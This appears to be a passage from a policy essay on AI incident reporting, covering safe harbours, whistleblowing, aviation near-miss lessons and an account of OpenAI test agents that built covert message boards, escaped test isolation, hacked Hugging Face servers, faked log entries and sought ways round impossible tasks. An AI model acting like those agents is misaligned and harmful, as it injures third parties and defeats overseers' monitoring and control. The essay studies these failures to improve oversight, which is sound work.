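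Suppose a safe harbour leads a laboratory to skip a safeguard that would have cost 500,000 dollars and prevented an expected million dollars of harm. Society is then 500,000 dollars worse off. If the laboratory's report lowers the chance of the same accident at five other laboratories by two percentage points each, it prevents a million dollars of expected harm, and the safe harbour produces a net gain of 500,000 dollars. If only one of the five acts on the report, the benefit falls to 200,000 dollars and society would have been better off without the rule. A safe harbour can therefore do net harm when too few laboratories act on the reports.

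Regulators would also lose some leverage. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), assessing a proposed framework for advanced AI, treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the framework's other obligations. Government evaluators could not block a model's release under that framework, so removing liability would leave little else to enforce it. This is a strong argument against protecting companies from claims over serious harm, but a weaker one against a near-miss rule that keeps penalties for concealment, recklessness and failure to repair.

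Flores, who commented on CircleID's article, may still be right to doubt that lawmakers would give AI companies the immunity that pilots have. IAPS proposed a different incentive, in which developers pay a deposit when they join and gradually get it back if they participate in good faith. This would not deprive anyone of evidence, but it would not reduce companies' fear of lawsuits either, and someone would have to judge good faith before returning the money.

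A pilot could show whether protection changes behaviour. Auditors would search a random sample of each laboratory's logs before the pilot and again a year into it, and record what share of the near misses they found had already been reported to the receiver. If the share rose from 20% to 60%, the protection would probably be part of the reason. A rise in the number of reports alone would be weak evidence. Congress would also have to guarantee that reports made during the pilot stayed protected after it ended, because the lapses of the 2015 Act have given companies reason to doubt temporary promises.

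### Researchers who test models from outside

Independent researchers need protection from the laboratories. Researchers who test a chatbot for dangerous answers may break terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and the company could threaten to sue them or close their accounts. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want companies to publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow them in good faith. They also recommend a reporting form that lets researchers stay anonymous while they help the company reproduce the flaw.

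A safe harbour for researchers is easier to grant than one for laboratories, because a company can give up its own right to sue without new legislation. But the promise doesn't bind anyone else. If a researcher's test agent broke into a hospital, the hospital could still sue and a prosecutor could still bring charges. Many flaws also work on several companies' models, so a promise from one laboratory protects only part of the research. Longpre and Appel propose a central body to pass flaw reports to everyone affected.

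### Employees who report their employer

A safe harbour limits the use of evidence against a company, whereas a whistleblower law protects an employee who may be supplying that evidence. Wei and Heim sensibly leave whistleblowing out of their study of incident reporting, but a safe harbour still has to allow for it. The safe harbour should forbid a company from calling an event confidential to stop an engineer from telling a regulator what she saw.

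SB 53 protects developers' employees who report certain risks or breaches of the law, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final Act mainly covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. If the company retaliates, they can sue and recover their lawyers' fees.

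An engineer who reports that an agent tried an expired password would often fall outside that protection. A failed login is not a catastrophic danger, and she may work on a product team rather than a safety team. California's general whistleblower law would help her if she reasonably believed that someone had broken a law, but many near misses involve no violation. In those cases she depends on her employer's policy. A safe harbour could therefore require a company to protect the employee who first raised the event before the company can claim protection itself.

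## From report to changed practice

Legal protection can persuade a laboratory to report a near miss, but somebody still has to act on the report, and several of the schemes described so far were weakest at this step.

Suppose a laboratory, called the reporter in this section, tells a shared receiver that agents in separate tests have been leaving each other messages on a server meant for software downloads. It takes seven steps to get from that report to safer servers at the other laboratories.

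| Step | Who does it | Where it tends to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The receiver's analysts | Nobody came to harm, so the report waits behind those where somebody did |
| Questions to the reporter | An analyst who can phone the engineers | The report is anonymous, or lawyers answer for the engineers |
| Search for similar events | The receiver, which has reports from every laboratory | Each laboratory describes the same failure differently |
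| Root-cause analysis | The laboratory's engineers, joined by outsiders if the event is serious | It ends at the first fault that somebody can repair |
| Recommendation | The receiver, or a group of companies like the airlines' safety team | It is too general, or names nobody who should act |
| Answer to the reporter | The receiver | Nobody sends one, and engineers stop reporting |
| Check of the fix | An inspector, an auditor or a peer from another company | Nobody has the job |

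Root-cause analysis is the easiest step to finish too early. For example, an engineer may find that a server accepted messages, and block them. If she asks why agents in separate tests could reach the same messages, she may learn that all the tests shared one password. If she then asks why nobody objected to the shared password, she may find that her colleagues had never thought of the server as connecting the tests. Of these findings, only the last helps a laboratory that uses a different server.

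NASA's aviation system leaves out the final check on purpose, whereas the nuclear operators' institute makes it part of its inspections.

### 15,214 close encounters near one airport

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National airport. According to Michigan Public (2025), the NTSB then went through records of earlier traffic and found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aircraft from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 13 a day. In 85 of them, or about one every two weeks, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

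People had also written an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport, according to NTSB's *Safety Data and SMS Presentation* (2026). These reports described helicopters flying above the recommended altitude, radio problems and controllers covering combined positions, all of which resembled the circumstances of the crash. The 85 closest events alone averaged about 26 a year, so some of them probably went unreported.

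The position data that showed the danger was already in aircraft recorders, radar data and other surveillance systems. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters the FAA "could have used" the data "any time". But the FAA reviewed near-collisions case by case, according to Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds*, and each one had ended safely. The FAA was also supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had done so near Washington.

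The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that local controllers and other helicopter operators had warned the FAA about trouble spots, and that the agency did not act on their recommendations. Unlike the FAA, which had data but did not analyse it, the army lacked the data. It did not monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports and took little part in reporting systems, so its safety staff did not know that pilots routinely flew above the route's altitude limit.

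The 15,214 events may have looked less alarming in 2024 than they do in hindsight. They were equivalent to 1.6% of commercial operations at an airport where helicopters and airliners shared the sky every day, and an analyst would have had other airports to watch. That excuse is weaker for the 85, and it does not apply to the controllers' warnings, which did not depend on statistics. The process seems to have lacked a rule requiring a named official to review the route after a certain number of close calls and either change it or explain in writing why not.

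The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the army. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), an article by the pilots' union ALPA, lists prompt notice after near-collisions and independent audits of safety management among them. The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, and Homendy called the final report "just the first step".

### The warnings inside OpenAI

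OpenAI also had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission in late May 2026. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

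Between those dates, on 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, according to OpenAI's technical report. Staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and noticed that agents were using a software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and told the supplier. Tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet by another route and built a new message board. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

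Each warning failed at a different step. The May observation did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The June alarm reached them, but they judged it harmless enough to let the test continue. In July, engineers repaired the server but restarted tests that gave agents the same reasons to look for a way out. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary, published the same day, uses "should have" instead, which would be more useful to a plaintiff.

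Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI to look at its own agents, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Once the companies compared evidence, they connected the two cases in less than a day. A receiver with reports from both companies could have made the same connection.

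### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI investigated with its own staff, outside lawyers and specialists assisting them, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also let in three researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

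The researchers had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's suggestion, whether the test itself contributed. The researchers took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They could interview staff and ask for data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model that had done most of the damage.

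OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196. To test whether the collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the message board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Any outsider who has to work with evidence chosen by a company can use this simple check.

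About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Three people could not read all of that, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They did not notice some of its mistakes for a while, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

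### What other laboratories could use

The most useful lesson concerns tasks that can't be solved. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues likewise found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Another laboratory can check its tests for such tasks, give agents an acceptable way to stop, and reward them for saying that a task is broken. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a broken tool instead.

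A second lesson is that two tests are not isolated from each other if both can write to the same server, even if that server has an innocent purpose. Laboratories can look for such servers without knowing anything about OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also tests some internal models without the safeguards it gives customers, to measure what the models can do. In a later experiment, agents attacked outside infrastructure over 100 times less often when given the customer version's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and it tuned the monitoring knowing what had happened.

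Its new rule for serious alarms is easier to copy. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

### What the outsiders did not examine

OpenAI and the researchers agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, how the company had investigated and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The researchers also did not study the earlier events in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. No one independent of OpenAI has therefore publicly explained why staff let the June test run, or established whether similar behaviour was common. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its response to the early signs.

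OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 extracts from agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and others were paraphrased. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the researchers' conclusions, except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted a neutral party with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB.

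The researchers give that view some support. They wrote that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, although they stand by their findings. Investigators who rely on companies to invite them back have a reason to be gentle. But OpenAI had no obligation to admit anyone, and it widened the researchers' access twice.

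### Whether other companies then searched their own logs

The timing suggests that the disclosure prompted others to look. OpenAI went public on 21 July, and Anthropic began its review of transcripts two days later. Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR (2026) ran an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. OpenAI searched more widely and found the Australian health-portal breach.

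The companies might have found out anyway, and Hugging Face's own announcement may have prompted some of them. But Anthropic's incidents went back to January, so its logs had contained the evidence for months, much as the flight records near Washington had. Google kept quiet about its model's break-ins until a newspaper asked, so one company's openness can lead others to search without getting them to publish what they find.

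### Investigators with a right of entry

In its brief, GovAI proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, along with rules on preserving data and follow-up on repairs. It also calls for more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, which would have shortened the five days in which Hugging Face's attacker was not publicly identified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency that would find root causes and recommend fixes.

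The NTSB is the obvious model, because it can demand records and companies that assist an investigation can't edit its report. It can't impose a fix, but the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to it and give reasons for any refusal. An AI version could require the same reply from a laboratory, then have an outsider repeat the original test on the repaired system.

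The Hugging Face case also shows which records laboratories should preserve. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the timing. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained powers that might have let them alter it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, though only in small and obvious experiments. While a test is running, laboratories should therefore copy logs, with times, to a place that agents can't reach. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need organisational records, such as approvals and escalation routes. Without those, nobody can learn much from a decision like the one on 27 June.

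Cost is a fair objection to investigating every event. If each of 10,000 events needed as much computing as this one, the computing would cost 4 billion dollars. Ten investigations a year would cost about 4 million dollars, plus salaries, which the leading laboratories could afford. Choosing which ten to investigate is harder. An agency that picked only events with victims would have missed the June alarm, so it should also be able to investigate near misses.

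Companies also have secrets to protect, including how they train models and which flaws they have not yet fixed. They could ask to leave out a passage, but an independent official should decide. The public report could state that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusions, as this one did.

The security objection is harder to answer, because an investigator who takes away transcripts of a successful attack becomes a target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either incident. Reading the material on the laboratory's premises reduces this risk but leaves the investigator dependent on the laboratory's computers. For most cases, reading on the premises is probably still better, provided that the law, not the company, determines what the investigator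 may see.

### How to judge a reporting scheme

Four measures show more about whether a scheme works than the number of reports does.

When the receiver publishes the share of reports it has answered, it should count only replies that tell the reporter what will change or why nothing will, because automatic acknowledgements would otherwise bring the figure to 100%. It should also publish how many of its recommendations led to a tested fix.

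The measured time to warning depends on the date it is counted from. Public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach came 56 days after 26 May, which is around when OpenAI staff first saw the behaviour. It came 24 days after the June alarm and two days after the alarm on 19 July. Counting from the last of these dates would make a reporting scheme look very fast. A scheme should instead count from the earliest record that somebody at the company had seen, and report the slowest cases as well as the median.

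A repeated failure is one whose cause an earlier warning had already described. The follow-up was at fault if the laboratory ignored the warning, and the recommendation was at fault if the laboratory applied the recommended fix but the failure returned. Counts of repeated failures, like counts of near misses, mean little without the number of runs or agent-hours.

The most revealing measure is the share of events that nobody reported but that people discovered in other ways, such as log audits, complaints from victims or news stories. Automated monitoring alone is not a complete check. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

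Two imperfect searches can even give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose staff report 40 near misses in a year, an audit of the same logs finds 50, and ten appear in both lists. The audit suggests that staff report one event in five (10 of 50). If that holds generally, the 40 reports represent about 200 events:

total ≈ (reported × found by audit) ÷ found by both = 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200

The two lists together contain 80 different events, so about 120 remain unknown. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The method assumes that appearing in one list doesn't change an event's chance of appearing in the other. Conspicuous events are likely to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. The method also misses events that left no trace for either search to find.
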